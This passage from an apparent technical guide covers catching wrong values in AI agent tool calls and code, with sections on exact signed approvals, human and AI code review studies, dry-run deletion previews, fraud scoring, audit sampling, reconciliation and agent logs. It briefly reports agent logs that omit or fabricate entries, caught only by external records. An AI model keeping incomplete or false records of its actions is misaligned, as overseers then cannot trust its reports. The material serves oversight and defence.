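The prompt should also make a repeated problem look more serious. Some participants in Berlin said that if they noticed a wrong transfer, they would cancel it, log in again and re-enter the details, but would trust the device if the same error appeared again. A person might likewise approve a refused payment when an agent tries it a second time, so the new prompt should state that someone has already refused it and why.

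### Asking for the value instead of a yes

A person can click "approve" without reading anything, but has to find the correct amount before entering it. In online banking, the customer can enter the critical details on a trusted device instead of checking details that an untrusted computer displays. Kiljan, Vranken and van Eekelen (2016) call this approach "What You Enter Is What You Sign" in *User-friendly Manual Transfer of Authenticated Online Banking Transaction Data*.

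Many German banks had customers approve transfers with a small card reader. The customer typed some of the transfer details into it, and the bank card calculated a code valid only for those details. Alhanahnah and Chadwick call this method failsafe, because a customer who makes a mistake stops the payment. With a yes-or-no prompt, a customer who overlooks an error lets the payment through.

For the March invoice, the approval software could show the purchase order and ask the employee to type the amount owed. The employee enters 4180, and the software compares it with the 4810 in the call and stops the payment. The software must not also show the agent's amount, or a busy employee will copy it. As with a visual check, an account number has to come from the supplier file, not the invoice.

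Typing a full European account number takes time, so a shorter entry may be more practical. Haupert suggests hiding part of a saved account number and having the customer fill it in. If an employee enters the last four digits from the supplier file, only about one unrelated account in 10,000 will match. *Riddle me this* (2023) proposes asking the customer a question that software generates from the transfer. If malware has changed the transfer but still shows the customer the original, the customer's answer will fit the original, and the bank will notice the mismatch.

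These methods deserve more trust than a plain prompt because of how they work, but none of the experiments above measured how often they catch altered values. They also annoy people. When Paulisch and colleagues tested security puzzles for online banking, participants asked for versions that didn't make them pick out numbers and add them up. In another test, transferring data to a code-generating device often failed, and people became so focused on getting it to work that they only wanted to finish. A company should therefore reserve these methods for large payments, new accounts and permanent deletions.

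### Making the approval valid for one exact call

An approval protects the owner only if the software then runs the call the person saw. Banks have a rule for this that ties the customer's code to the amount and the payee. The BSI, Germany's federal office for information security, also requires codes to expire after a limited time and recommends generating them on a separate device where possible.

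Agent software can follow the same principle. When the person approves, the approval device calculates a hash of the complete call and signs it together with an expiry time:

```
approval = sign(device_key, hash(tool, arguments), call_id, expires_at)

Before running the call, check that:
  the signature is valid
  hash(tool, arguments) for this call matches the approval
  call_id matches and has not been used before
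  the current time is before expires_at
```

As with the bank's code, changing the amount after the approval stops the payment. The call number prevents the agent from using one approval to pay twice. The expiry time prevents it from using the approval next month, when the supplier's account may have changed. The device should build its display from the same data it signs. Otherwise, the signature could cover a transaction the person never saw, as it did at Bybit.

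This check, like a policy rule, has to read the final values, so either the program that makes the payment or the bank should verify the approval.

For some calls, keeping the arguments unchanged after approval isn't enough. Suppose a person approves the deletion of `/data/reports/tmp` when it contains 12 temporary files. Before the command runs, another program saves a finished report there. The path is still the one the person approved, but the deletion now destroys the report. The approval should therefore cover the list of files, and the tool should delete only those 12.

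With exact approvals, even a legitimate change requires a new approval. If the agent corrects a spelling mistake in the payment reference, the hash changes and the employee receives another prompt. A developer can leave harmless content fields out of the hash, but only after confirming that no later program uses them to make a decision. A harmless-looking payment reference, for example, may determine which invoice the supplier's software marks as paid.

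## Reviewing code and commands for wrong values

In code review, a colleague, or increasingly an AI model, reads a proposed change before it becomes part of a shared program. This is much like approving a payment, because the team wants the change and the code is valid, but one value in it may be wrong. Programmers usually take longer over a review than a person approving a payment, who may have ten seconds to compare a few numbers. A wrong value in code can do more damage than one in a single tool call, because the program uses it every time it runs.

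### Three mistakes in valid code

```python
# Swapped arguments
def pay(from_account, to_account, cents): ...
pay(supplier_account, company_account, 418000)

# Wrong constant
MAX_REFUND_CENTS = 1_000_000   # EUR 1,000

# Path one level too high
tmp = Path("/data/reports/tmp")
shutil.rmtree(tmp.parent)
```

The call to `pay` would take €4,180 from the supplier and give it to the company. An extra zero makes the refund limit €10,000 instead of €1,000. `rmtree` deletes a folder and everything in it, and `.parent` makes it delete the folder that holds the finished reports.

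Python accepts all three. A reviewer has clues that someone approving a payment may lack, such as the names `from_account` and `to_account` and the comment beside the limit. But a reviewer who trusts that comment may read the number as €1,000.

### Finding swapped arguments automatically

Many detectors for swapped arguments compare the names of the values in a call with the parameter names in the function's definition. Rice and colleagues used this approach in a 2017 study at Google and showed that a mismatch between the names often points to a bug, according to *Detecting Argument-Swap Bugs Using Context-Enhanced Code Representations* (Das, Aman and colleagues, 2026).

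Das and colleagues tested a simple version on Python code. It splits each name into words and calculates a score:

```
score = 2 × shared words / (words in argument + words in parameter)
```

The argument `img_width` scores 0.67 against a parameter called `width` and 0 against one called `height`. The check averages the scores of the two arguments and accepts their order if the average is above 0.5. The check wouldn't work for `pay`, because each argument shares only the word "account" with either parameter. The average is exactly 0.5 in both orders, so the check would flag the correct call as well as the swapped one.

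*DeepBugs* (2018) describes detectors that learn which names have related meanings, even if the names share no words. The detectors are trained on ordinary code, which is mostly correct, and on copies with deliberate mistakes. Working with 150,000 JavaScript files, the developers found 102 real mistakes, and 68% of the warnings were correct, which implies about 150 warnings. These figures cover all the detectors together, not just the one for swapped arguments.

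A function's parameter names can be hard to find. For 89% of the calls in Das and colleagues' Python collection, the function was defined in another file. Their detector, BugProbe, works without the definition by using the code around the call, including earlier lines that mention the same names.

| Detector | Swapped calls caught | Correct calls flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Name comparison | 94.5% | 31.0% |
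| DeepBugs, rebuilt for Python | 82.3% | 18.8% |
| BugProbe | 92.5% | 10.4% |

Das and colleagues also tested the two learned detectors on 55 real bugs from the history of public projects, each paired with its corrected version. BugProbe was 80.9% accurate, while DeepBugs was 53.6% accurate, hardly better than guessing.

The false alarm rates are a bigger problem in real code than in the main test, which contained as many swapped calls as correct ones. Real swaps are much rarer. *Out of Sight, Out of Place* (2020) reports 154 of them in 417 million lines of C and C++, found by combining name comparison with statistics from existing code. If one call in 10,000 has swapped arguments, BugProbe would probably catch it but would also flag about 1,040 correct calls. Reporting only the most certain cases would reduce the false alarms but would also miss more swaps.

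Passing arguments in the wrong order is easier to prevent than to detect. Python lets a programmer name each argument, as in `pay(from_account=company_account, to_account=supplier_account, cents=418000)`, so that their order doesn't matter. Tool calls already name their arguments, but an agent can still put the supplier's account under the wrong name.

### People supervising a coding agent

Comparing names won't reveal that a refund limit is ten times too high, so someone has to check what the code does. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people do this when an agent writes the code. Each of 36 participants, most of them intermediate Python programmers, had an agent write six short functions. Two of the agent's first versions were correct, two failed the supplied checks, and two had a silent defect, meaning that the code was wrong but passed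 the checks. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They were often confident when they failed, rating their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 (79%) of the 43 failed tasks with valid ratings.

| Silent defect | Resolved |
|---|---|
| `<=` instead of `<`, which merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 (8%) |
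| drops people who attend more than one class | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| keeps a machine's first reading instead of its latest | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| keeps a person's first listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 (45%) |
| treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different labels | 6 of 12 (50%) |
| ignores a refund instead of subtracting it | 9 of 12 (75%) |

The hardest defect to notice adds one character to a comparison, which makes it the most similar to a single wrong value. One task isn't enough to show that small differences are generally harder to notice. But the results range from 8% to 75%, so the 39% average is a poor guide to any particular defect.

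Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time probably went into fixing the defect, so asking every reviewer to spend twice as long might help less than these figures suggest.

The kind of check mattered more than whether participants checked at all. Participants went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, but in 23 of those they did only something general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. To expose the refund defect, a participant could enter a charge and an equal refund for the same person and see whether the total was zero. Participants produced evidence that exposed the defect in 35 tasks, but in five of those they didn't realise what it meant.

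After participants saw their results for the first three tasks, their success rate on silent defects rose from 28% to 51%. They didn't check more often afterward, but their checks were better targeted. A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the difference could be chance.

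### Telling reviewers what to look for

Experiments on security defects suggest that a specific request helps reviewers. For *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues had 146 people review a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays. Some received code that put outside text directly into a database command, a well-known weakness called SQL injection. The others received code that accepted a number without checking its range, so a user could gain an advantage by entering a negative number.

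Reviewers found the SQL injection much more easily, probably because textbooks show the same pattern. The unchecked number is more like a wrong refund amount, because nothing about it looks like an attack. Braz and colleagues then told participants the code contained a vulnerability, without naming it, and let them look again. Many who had missed it then found it, but 60 of the 146 still did not.

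*Less is More* (2022) reports a later experiment with 150 participants. Some received no security instructions, some were told to focus on security, and others received one of two security checklists. Those told to focus on security were at least eight times more likely to find the vulnerability than those given no security instructions. The checklists didn't improve detection further. A team might therefore do better to ask reviewers to check every amount, recipient and path than to give them a long form, although the experiment didn't test whether reviewers find ordinary wrong values.

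Experience helps less reliably. In a study published in 2013, none of the 30 developers hired to review a small web application found all seven known vulnerabilities, and more experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate. Dissanayake and colleagues found that advanced programmers resolved 57% of silent defects and beginners 17%, but those groups had only seven and six people.

### AI code reviewers

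A team can also have a second model review the agent's code. Recent tests of this mostly use real mistakes by agents or programmers, so they give only a rough idea of how often an AI reviewer would catch one altered limit or path in otherwise correct code.

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on 90 patches, or proposed changes, that agents had written for the web framework Django. The models could read the surrounding code and run their own tests. All 90 patches had passed the original tests, but stricter tests and a later review of the labels classified 55 as wrong. The effort setting in the table controls how much work a model does before it answers.

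| Reviewer and effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches not accepted | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 37 of 55 | 2 of 35 | $0.044 |
| Opus 5.5, high | 25 of 55 | 2 of 35 | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5, low | 36 of 55 | 2 of 35 | $0.023 |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 27 of 55 | 3 of 35 | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 43 of 55 | 2 of 35 | $0.002 |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 28 of 55 | 4 of 35 | $0.008 |

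At high effort, Opus had a catch rate of 55% and a false alarm rate of 6%. If one patch in six is wrong, as Shen and colleagues estimate for Django patches that pass the original tests, its review would lower the share of accepted patches that are wrong to about one in 11. That is a useful improvement for 12 cents, but it still leaves many wrong patches.

The true catch rate may be higher. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the written task may not require what the stricter test checks, so some apparent misses could be correct decisions. A Claude model made that assessment, and no person has repeated it. Shen and Zhang work for a company whose software has an AI review every code change, though they conclude that no setting they tested is a strong safeguard.

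Other tests give very different catch rates. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers on 174 past changes that had each introduced a known defect. The best reviewers, which ran on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini, found about a third of the defects. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1%, although AI judges rated 78.0% of its comments as useful. A team that judged it only by its comments would greatly overestimate how many defects it catches.

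Newer models find more bugs. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues traced 1,000 known bugs in public projects to the changes that introduced them. Claude Opus 5 identified 71.9% of the bugs in its first five comments, compared with 47.7% for Opus 4.6, from about five months earlier. Every change in the test contained a bug, so there is no false alarm rate.

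AI reviewers often miss bugs in files they have opened. In Yang and colleagues' analysis, the models opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of reviews but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They spent most of their steps reading and searching, and ran code in only 8%. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because it relied on a code comment and a change description that both described what the code should have done. The comment "EUR 1,000" beside the refund limit could mislead a model in the same way.

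A similar error can happen with paths. In an example from *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026), a file of instructions for coding agents referred to a folder that didn't exist. A human reviewer noticed this, but the AI tool OpenCode praised the file for its correct folder structure. A single command to list the folder would have shown that it was missing.

Published rankings are a poor basis for choosing a reviewer, partly because every vendor that publishes a benchmark ranks first on it, as *CodeReviewBench* (2026) points out. A team can learn more by testing a reviewer on past mistakes from its own code, along with enough correct changes to measure false alarms.

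### Would a real team do better?

Reviewers in an experiment don't know the project, can't ask colleagues and lose nothing if the code fails, so a real team might catch more errors. Low stakes probably mattered. One participant in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues said they would have checked a serious task more carefully.

Missing context is a weaker explanation for the human results. Dissanayake and colleagues gave participants a written brief with all the requirements, and each task involved a single function. Braz and colleagues made sure the visible code was enough to find either vulnerability.

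In a real project, the necessary information may be much harder to find. Yang and colleagues also tested AI reviewers on 800 changes from one large company, where performance fell by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the company's bugs were visible from the changed lines alone, compared with 46.1% in the public projects. Team members may know things that the model doesn't, but they miss bugs too. Half of the 1,000 public tasks involve bugs that people found only after the change had become part of the program. The researchers chose that proportion, so it doesn't show how often teams miss bugs.

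### Listing the values that changed

Reviewers need less background knowledge if they can see where each correct value comes from. A review can start with a list of every constant, argument, path, default setting and comparison operator that the change adds or alters.

| Value | Before | After | Source of the correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund limit | 100,000 cents | 1,000,000 cents | refund policy: €1,000 |
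| account to pay from | `company_account` | `supplier_account` | invoice: the company owes the supplier |
| folder to delete | `/data/reports/tmp` | `/data/reports` | request: temporary files only |

Ordinary software can fill in the middle columns by comparing the two versions of the code. The last column should come from the policy, the invoice or the person who requested the change, not from the agent that wrote the code. If nobody can name a source for a value, the reviewer should ask before accepting it.

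Smaller changes are easier to review. Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers were less likely to find a bug in a larger change or in one that mixed several kinds of files. Splitting an agent's work into smaller changes also gives a human reviewer fewer values to check at once.

### Testing each value

Each value on the list needs a test that would fail if the value were wrong. For the refund limit, two amounts are enough:

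```python
assert refund_allowed(100_000)        # EUR 1,000.00
assert not refund_allowed(100_001)    # EUR 1,000.01
```

The second line fails with the faulty limit. For the payment, the test has to run the code that calls `pay` and check which account loses money. Testing `pay` alone would miss the mistake, because the function works correctly and the error is in the call. For the clean-up, the test can create a throwaway folder with a temporary file in `tmp` and a finished report one level up, then check that only the report remains. This test should run where it can't reach real files, since a test of deletion safeguards caused the 700 GB loss in August.

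Developers can check their tests with mutation testing, which means changing a value in the code on purpose and seeing whether any test fails. *STMutants* (Kabir, Islam and Lou, 2026) used this method on tests that AI models had written for programs that control industrial machines. GPT-5.2's tests detected 34 of 41 altered constants (83%), and Claude Sonnet 4.5's detected 35 (85%). The tests did worse when a mistake took several steps to show. For one program that goes through a long sequence of states, Claude's tests detected only 1 of 10 alterations.

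The models in that experiment wrote their tests from the correct program, but an agent that tests its own faulty code may copy the mistake into the test. The test then checks for a limit of 1,000,000 cents and passes. The expected result should come from the last column of the list, not from the code.

### Previewing a destructive command

An agent may write a delete command and run it only once, so nobody will have written tests for it. The agent or a reviewer can still check what it would do before it runs. Some tools have a preview built in. `git clean -n` lists the files that `git clean` would remove, and `rsync --dry-run` lists what a copying job would change. Before deleting rows from a database, a developer can list them by running a `SELECT` with the same condition.

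The usual delete command, `rm`, has no preview, but a few lines can provide one:

```bash
target=$(realpath -- "$CLEANUP_DIR")
find "$target" -type f > /var/tmp/to_delete.txt
wc -l < /var/tmp/to_delete.txt
grep -v '^/data/reports/tmp/' /var/tmp/to_delete.txt
```

The first two lines work out the real folder and save a list of its files. The third counts them, so a reviewer who expects 12 temporary files will notice a count of 240. The last line prints every file outside the permitted folder and should print nothing. If `CLEANUP_DIR` is set to `/data/reports`, that line prints the finished reports.

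The deletion should then use the saved list, so that files added since the preview stay in place. When a person must approve the deletion, the prompt can show the number of files to be deleted and any that are outside the permitted folder, since this information is much easier to judge than the command itself.

Some commands start scripts whose effects are hard to predict. The developer can run these on a copy of the folder, in an environment that can't reach the original, and check what changed. This takes longer. It may also miss effects that depend on the live system, so a command that could destroy important data also needs a recent backup that the agent can't delete.

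## Finding bad values after the action has run

Checks made after an action can use its real result, such as the payment the bank made or the files left in the folder. They come too late to prevent the first loss, so they work much better for actions that can be undone. A backup, for example, lets the owner undo a wrong deletion, but only if someone notices the missing files while the backup still exists.

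### When a later check is enough

A later check is enough if the owner can reverse the action or accept the largest possible loss before the check. The clean-up case meets the first condition if the tool moves files to a holding folder for 30 days and someone reviews that folder every week. Refunds can meet the second. A shop that limits refunds to €2,000 a day and checks all of them weekly can lose at most €14,000 before a check. If the check misses some wrong refunds, the losses can continue into the next week and exceed that limit.

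A payment to a stranger's account usually meets neither condition. British businesses recovered well under half of their invoice fraud losses in 2025. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), which covers fraud by employees, managers and owners, reports that the defrauded organisation recovered nothing in 56% of cases and everything in 15%. Payee checks should therefore run before the payment.

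A later check can still stop the next loss. An agent that has the wrong account on file will pay it again every month. In ACFE's data, the median loss was $40,000 for frauds caught within six months and $100,000 for those caught in the next six months. For the 5% that lasted more than five years, the median was $1.1 million.

### Scoring actions against past behaviour

Card companies process too many purchases to check each one by hand, so they score them and investigate the most suspicious. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017), in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe a system with five layers:

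1. The payment terminal or server checks such things as the PIN and the balance.
2. Fixed rules block purchases that are clearly fraudulent.
3. Scoring rules written by investigators rate the purchases that went through.
4. A classifier trained on past purchases rates them too.
5. Investigators phone the cardholders with the most suspicious purchases.

The last three layers work after the company has authorised the purchase. They use "features", numbers based on comparing the purchase with the cardholder's history, such as average spending or the place of the last purchase. One example scoring rule gives 0.95 to a purchase made on a different continent less than an hour after the previous one.

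A company can calculate similar features for an agent's calls. *Authorization Architectures* makes the general proposal: *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends comparing an agent's arguments, sequences of calls and use of resources with a learned baseline. With invented figures for normal behaviour, the running cases might look like this:

| Case | Feature | Usual range | This call |
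|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice, account | earlier payments to the account | 10 or more | 0 |
| Invoice, amount | amount ÷ supplier's average invoice | 0.8 to 1.3 | 1.15 |
| Refund | amount ÷ shop's average refund | 0.2 to 4 | 14 |
| Clean-up | files deleted | 5 to 40 | 240 |

Three of the four stand out. The payment of €4,810 doesn't, because this supplier's invoices normally vary by more than €630.

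### Thresholds and alert budgets

A threshold determines which scores produce an alert. In *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018) used 12 million real transactions from the payment company Worldline. Over one 15-day period, they measured how the share of fraudulent cards changed with the score.

| Cards | Share that were fraudulent |
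|---|---|
| All | 0.13% |
| Score above 0.95 | 23% |
| Score above 0.99 | 62% |

Precision is the share of alerts that turn out to be real. Raising the threshold improved precision here, but it also leaves more fraud without an alert.

Companies often set the alert threshold by how many alerts their investigators can handle. If an agent makes 10,000 payments a day and staff can investigate 20, the threshold is the score that 99.8% of payments fall below. The company has to recalculate it as the scores change. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) describes a similar detector, which uses recent scores to limit false alarms to 0.15% of legitimate transactions. Its precision was 85.7%, but it caught only 1,141 of 4,064 frauds, or 28%. Fraud made up 3.4% of that test set. If fraud made up 0.2%, as is typical of the card data Dal Pozzolo and colleagues used, the same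 catch and false alarm rates would give a precision of about 25%.

Recent precision figures from banks and regulators are hard to find. Older results from Dal Pozzolo and colleagues are still useful because the researchers tested their classifiers on more than 75 million real online purchases and assumed that investigators could check 100 cards a day. Their best classifier had an average precision of 39% by card on the 2014–2015 data, so about 61 of every 100 cardholders that investigators phoned would have had no fraud to report. Precision by transaction was 77%, because one stolen card often produces several fraudulent purchases. A company choosing a detector therefore needs to know which of the two measures a vendor is quoting.

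Accurate scores don't help if nobody has time to act on them. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in instant payments, includes a team of six analysts. When fraud rose to five times its normal rate, the scoring model still separated fraud from legitimate payments very well. But the policies for handling alerts caught only 9% to 16% of the fraud before the money moved, and victims lost between 37% and 59% of the value at stake. One policy produced 1,405 alerts a day against a limit of 900. These results come from a simulation, which didn't test whether more analysts would have solved the problem. An agent that repeats one mistake across hundreds of calls could overload a small team in the same way, so alerts with the same cause should go to an investigator as one group.

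### Late and missing labels

A classifier learns from labels that record whether each past action was sound or harmful. In card fraud detection, investigators check a few transactions and label them within a day or so. Cardholders report other frauds later, and the company eventually treats undisputed transactions as genuine. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues compared ways of using these quick and delayed labels.

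| Labels used for training | Card precision, 2013 | Card precision, 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Late labels only | 21% | 25% |
| Both kinds, mixed together | 22% | 25% |
| Investigators' labels only | 32% | 32% |
| Separate classifiers for each kind, then averaged | 35% | 37% |

Mixing the two kinds of labels was hardly better than using late labels alone, because the late labels far outnumbered the investigators' labels. Late labels also go out of date. When the researchers joined data from two different months to create a sudden change, card precision fell by 12.5% for the classifier trained on late labels and by 7.7% for the averaged pair. An agent's behaviour can change just as suddenly when its developer installs a new model.

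Treating undisputed transactions as genuine is riskier for agent actions than for card payments. A cardholder who sees a strange purchase has a reason to complain, but a customer who receives a refund of €845.00 instead of €84.50 doesn't. If the shop labels that refund "sound", the classifier learns that such refunds are normal.

A company that has just started using agents may have no labelled harmful calls. Until it has some, it will probably learn more from comparing records than from looking for outliers, meaning calls that differ from the rest. Carcillo and colleagues found that six outlier methods performed very poorly on card fraud.

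According to *FAA Framework* (2025), real alert systems also send investigators some random transactions, whatever their score. These random checks are meant to show what the scores miss, though using five of the 100 daily checks this way made the alerts less precise in Carcillo and colleagues' tests. Five a day for 60 days gives 300 checks, which is a small sample for a rare problem.

### Random samples

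Suppose 10 of an agent's 10,000 calls are bad and a reviewer checks 300 at random. Each bad call has a 97% chance of staying out of the sample, so the chance of finding at least one is:

```
1 − (1 − 300/10,000)^10 = 1 − 0.97^10 = 26%
```

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 10 bad calls, the reviewer has to check about 2,600 calls. That sample will contain only 2.6 of the bad calls on average, and the rest will remain undiscovered.

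These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every bad call. If they recognise 60%, the chance with 300 calls falls to about 17%, and a 95% chance takes about 4,300 calls. Auditors distinguish failing to recognise an error from sampling risk. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a standard from the US regulator of auditors, defines "sampling risk" as the possibility that a sample leads to a different conclusion from a check of every item. Checking more items reduces this risk but doesn't make a careless reviewer more likely to recognise a bad call.

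With a clean sample of 300, we can therefore be 95% confident only that fewer than about 100 of the 10,000 calls are bad. Random sampling is much better at finding common errors. If a mix-up of euros and cents had spoiled 200 of the calls, a sample of 300 would almost certainly include at least one of them.

### Sampling by amount

Auditors often care more about the money at risk than about the number of wrong payments. In monetary unit sampling, they select individual euros and check the payments those euros belong to, so a €1,000 payment is ten times as likely to be checked as a €100 payment.

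Suppose a company has paid out €2,000,000 and can tolerate an error of €50,000. The usual factor for 95% confidence, if the auditor expects no errors, is 3.0:

```
interval = €50,000 / 3.0        = €16,667
sample   = €2,000,000 / €16,667 = 120
```

The auditor picks a random starting point in the first €16,667, then takes every 16,667th euro after that. The factor works because if €50,000, or 2.5% of the total, were wrong, 120 random euros would all miss it only about 5% of the time.

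Expecting some errors makes the sample larger. In HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling tutorial*, the auditor tolerates an error of 3%, expects 1% and has to contact 219 customers. If the auditor expected no errors, the formula above would give a sample of 100.

To see which errors this method finds, suppose the €2,000,000 consists of 10,000 payments and ten of them are wrong. The table shows the approximate chance that a sample of 120 contains at least one of the ten.

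| The ten wrong payments | Random payments | Monetary unit sampling |
|---|---|---|
| €84.50 each, to the wrong customer | 11% | 5% |
| €845.00 each instead of €84.50 | 11% | 41% |
| €4,180 each, to a stranger | 11% | 94% |
| €16,667 or more each | 11% | 100% |

Adding a zero to a refund makes it ten times as likely to enter the sample, so the method is good at finding inflated amounts. A wrong recipient doesn't change the amount, so a small payment to the wrong person is still unlikely to be sampled. The average payment here is €200, so a plain random sample is better at finding wrong payments smaller than that. The method is also weak at finding underpayments. If the agent pays €418 instead of €4,180, the error cuts the chance of selection from 25% to 2.5%.

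The auditor must then project the errors found onto the rest of the money. If a payment of €4,810 should have been €4,180, about 13% of it is wrong, so the auditor counts 13% of the €16,667 interval, or roughly €2,180, as error. In an example from HighBond's *Monetary unit sampling*, there is a 95% probability that the error in an account is at most $28,702.70, just under the tolerable $29,000. Because this limit applies to the total, the account could still contain many small payments to the wrong people.

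### Digit tests

Another audit method looks at the first digits of all the amounts together. In many collections of financial figures, low first digits are more common than high ones, a pattern known as Benford's law:

```
share of amounts starting with d = log10(1 + 1/d)

d = 1: 30.1%    d = 4: 9.7%    d = 9: 4.6%
```

If employees split purchases to stay below a €5,000 approval limit, for example, too many amounts may start with 4. The test could also reveal an agent that regularly invents amounts, if certain digits appear too often in them.

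Checking the pattern of first digits can't catch the errors in the running cases. €4,180 and €4,810 both start with 4. An extra zero turns €84.50 into €845.00, but both start with 8, so even many such errors would leave the pattern unchanged. A wrong account doesn't affect the amount.

The test also works only when many amounts have been altered. Among 10,000 payments, about 969 should start with 4, but chance alone often moves that count by 30 in either direction, so ten bad payments would go unnoticed. Sound data can also fail the test. A shop that sells mostly €20 to €40 items will have far too many refunds starting with 2 and 3, because Benford's law applies only to amounts that range from very small to very large.

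### Comparing the result with the request

Reconciliation means comparing two records of the same events and explaining every difference. It can cover every call, whereas sampling catches a bad value only if that call happens to be picked, and scoring catches one only if it looks unusual. The bad values it finds depend on which records the company compares.

| Records compared | Tool changes €4,180 to €4,810 | Agent misreads €4,180 as €4,810 | €4,180 goes to a stranger |
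|---|---|---|---|
| Bank statement and agent's log | differ | agree | agree |
| Bank statement, order and supplier file | differ | differ | differ, unless the file is wrong too |
| Company's books and supplier's statement | €630 overpaid | €630 overpaid | invoice unpaid |

A company that compares only the first pair will find tampering but will accept the agent's own mistakes as correct. The last comparison is slow because suppliers may send statements only once a month, but a thief who has changed the company's supplier file can't easily change the supplier's books.

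The comparison should run in both directions. Matching each entry in the agent's log to a bank payment reveals logged payments that never happened, and matching each bank payment to a log entry reveals payments the agent or its software didn't record. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a constructed example in which an agent's log lists three external e-mails, but the mail gateway, which the agent doesn't control, lists four. The log's signatures are valid, but they protect only the entries that were recorded. Zhao also cites a test with 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications. Tamper protection on the log kept by the agent's own software flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

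For deletions, the company can compare sorted lists of files from before and after the clean-up:

```bash
comm -23 before.txt after.txt | grep -v '^/data/reports/tmp/'
```

The first command lists the files that have disappeared, and the second removes from that list the files that were meant to be deleted. The files still listed need to be restored. The lists should come from a program the agent can't alter.

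### Complaints and workplace fraud

People affected by a wrong action often notice it before any system does. ACFE's report covers 2,402 fraud cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, internal audit 15% and management review 13%. Just over half of the tips came from employees, 21% from customers and 11% from vendors.

| How the fraud came to light | Share of cases | Median time undetected |
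|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 months |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 months |
| Management review | 13% | 12 months |
| Account reconciliation | 5% | 8 months |
| Automated monitoring | 3% | 7 months |

Reconciliation and automated monitoring found frauds sooner but found only a few of the cases. The report can't show whether they would have found the other frauds sooner too, because they may work better on frauds that leave early traces in the accounts.

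The median duration for all cases was 12 months. Some types of fraud resemble the running cases. Billing schemes, such as false invoices, lasted a median of 14 months, and payment tampering, which includes changing the payee, lasted 13. Fraud at the cash register, which includes false refunds, lasted 12 months and had a much smaller median loss of $14,000.

These times may not apply directly to agents. Each investigator described the largest case they had worked on, and people had tried to hide the fraud in 89% of cases. An honest mistake by an agent should be easier to find. But the survey leaves out frauds that nobody discovered, and an agent has no coworkers who might become suspicious.

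Companies can make complaints more likely. Organisations with a formal way to report fraud had a median loss of $100,000 and found the fraud after 11 months, compared with $150,000 and 17 months for those without one. Better-run organisations may be more likely to have one, so it may not explain the whole difference. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes showing people affected by an agent's action what the action was, the reason given for it, who is responsible and how to get it corrected. After paying the March invoice, the company could send Northfield Paper the amount and the last four digits of the account, using contact details from before any recent change.

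Complaints mostly reveal errors that hurt the person who receives the message. Northfield Paper will ask about a missing €4,180 but may keep quiet about an extra €630. Nobody outside the company will miss the finished reports. The company should therefore focus its own reconciliation on overpayments, excessive refunds and internal files.

### What to log

All of these methods need records of more than the tool's name. Zhao points out that the minimum audit fields in AIMS, a draft internet standard for agent identity, include the requested action but leave out arguments such as the recipient. A log with only those fields would show that the agent sent a payment, but not who received it.

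Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose recording eight things for each action: the proposed call, the policy checks, any human approval, what ran, what changed, the sources used, the software versions and any delegation from another agent. For the March invoice, the most important parts might look like this:

```json
{
  "call_id": "PAY-0317",
  "proposed": {"account": "DE89370400440532013000",
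               "amount_cents": 418000},
  "executed": {"account": "DE89370400440532013000",
               "amount_cents": 481000},
  "sources": {"account": "supplier file, version 212",
              "amount_cents": "march_invoice.pdf, page 1"},
  "approval": {"by": "employee 27", "amount_cents": 418000},
  "before": {"invoice": "unpaid", "balance_cents": 9000000},
  "after": {"invoice": "paid", "balance_cents": 8519000}
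}
```

An investigator can see from this record that the agent proposed the correct amount, an employee approved it, and something changed it afterwards. Without the executed value, the record would show nothing wrong. That value and the balances should come from the bank, and the approval should come from the system where the employee gave it. The log should also keep a copy or a hash of the invoice in case someone replaces the file.

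Separate fields also make searching practical. When Bindschaedler and colleagues searched simulated logs for particular policy decisions, every result from a structured search was relevant, compared with 1.3% of results from a plain text search. Their full system added 512 bytes per action, or about 5 MB for 10,000 calls. In their tests, it detected every edit, deletion and reordering of existing entries. It doesn't guarantee that every action reaches the log, so the company still needs the bank's record.

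Gaps in the log limit what an auditor can conclude. If a storage fault destroys the approval records for one afternoon, the auditor can't tell whether anyone approved that afternoon's payments. Zhao recommends reporting such a case as undecidable and naming the missing record, instead of reporting a violation.

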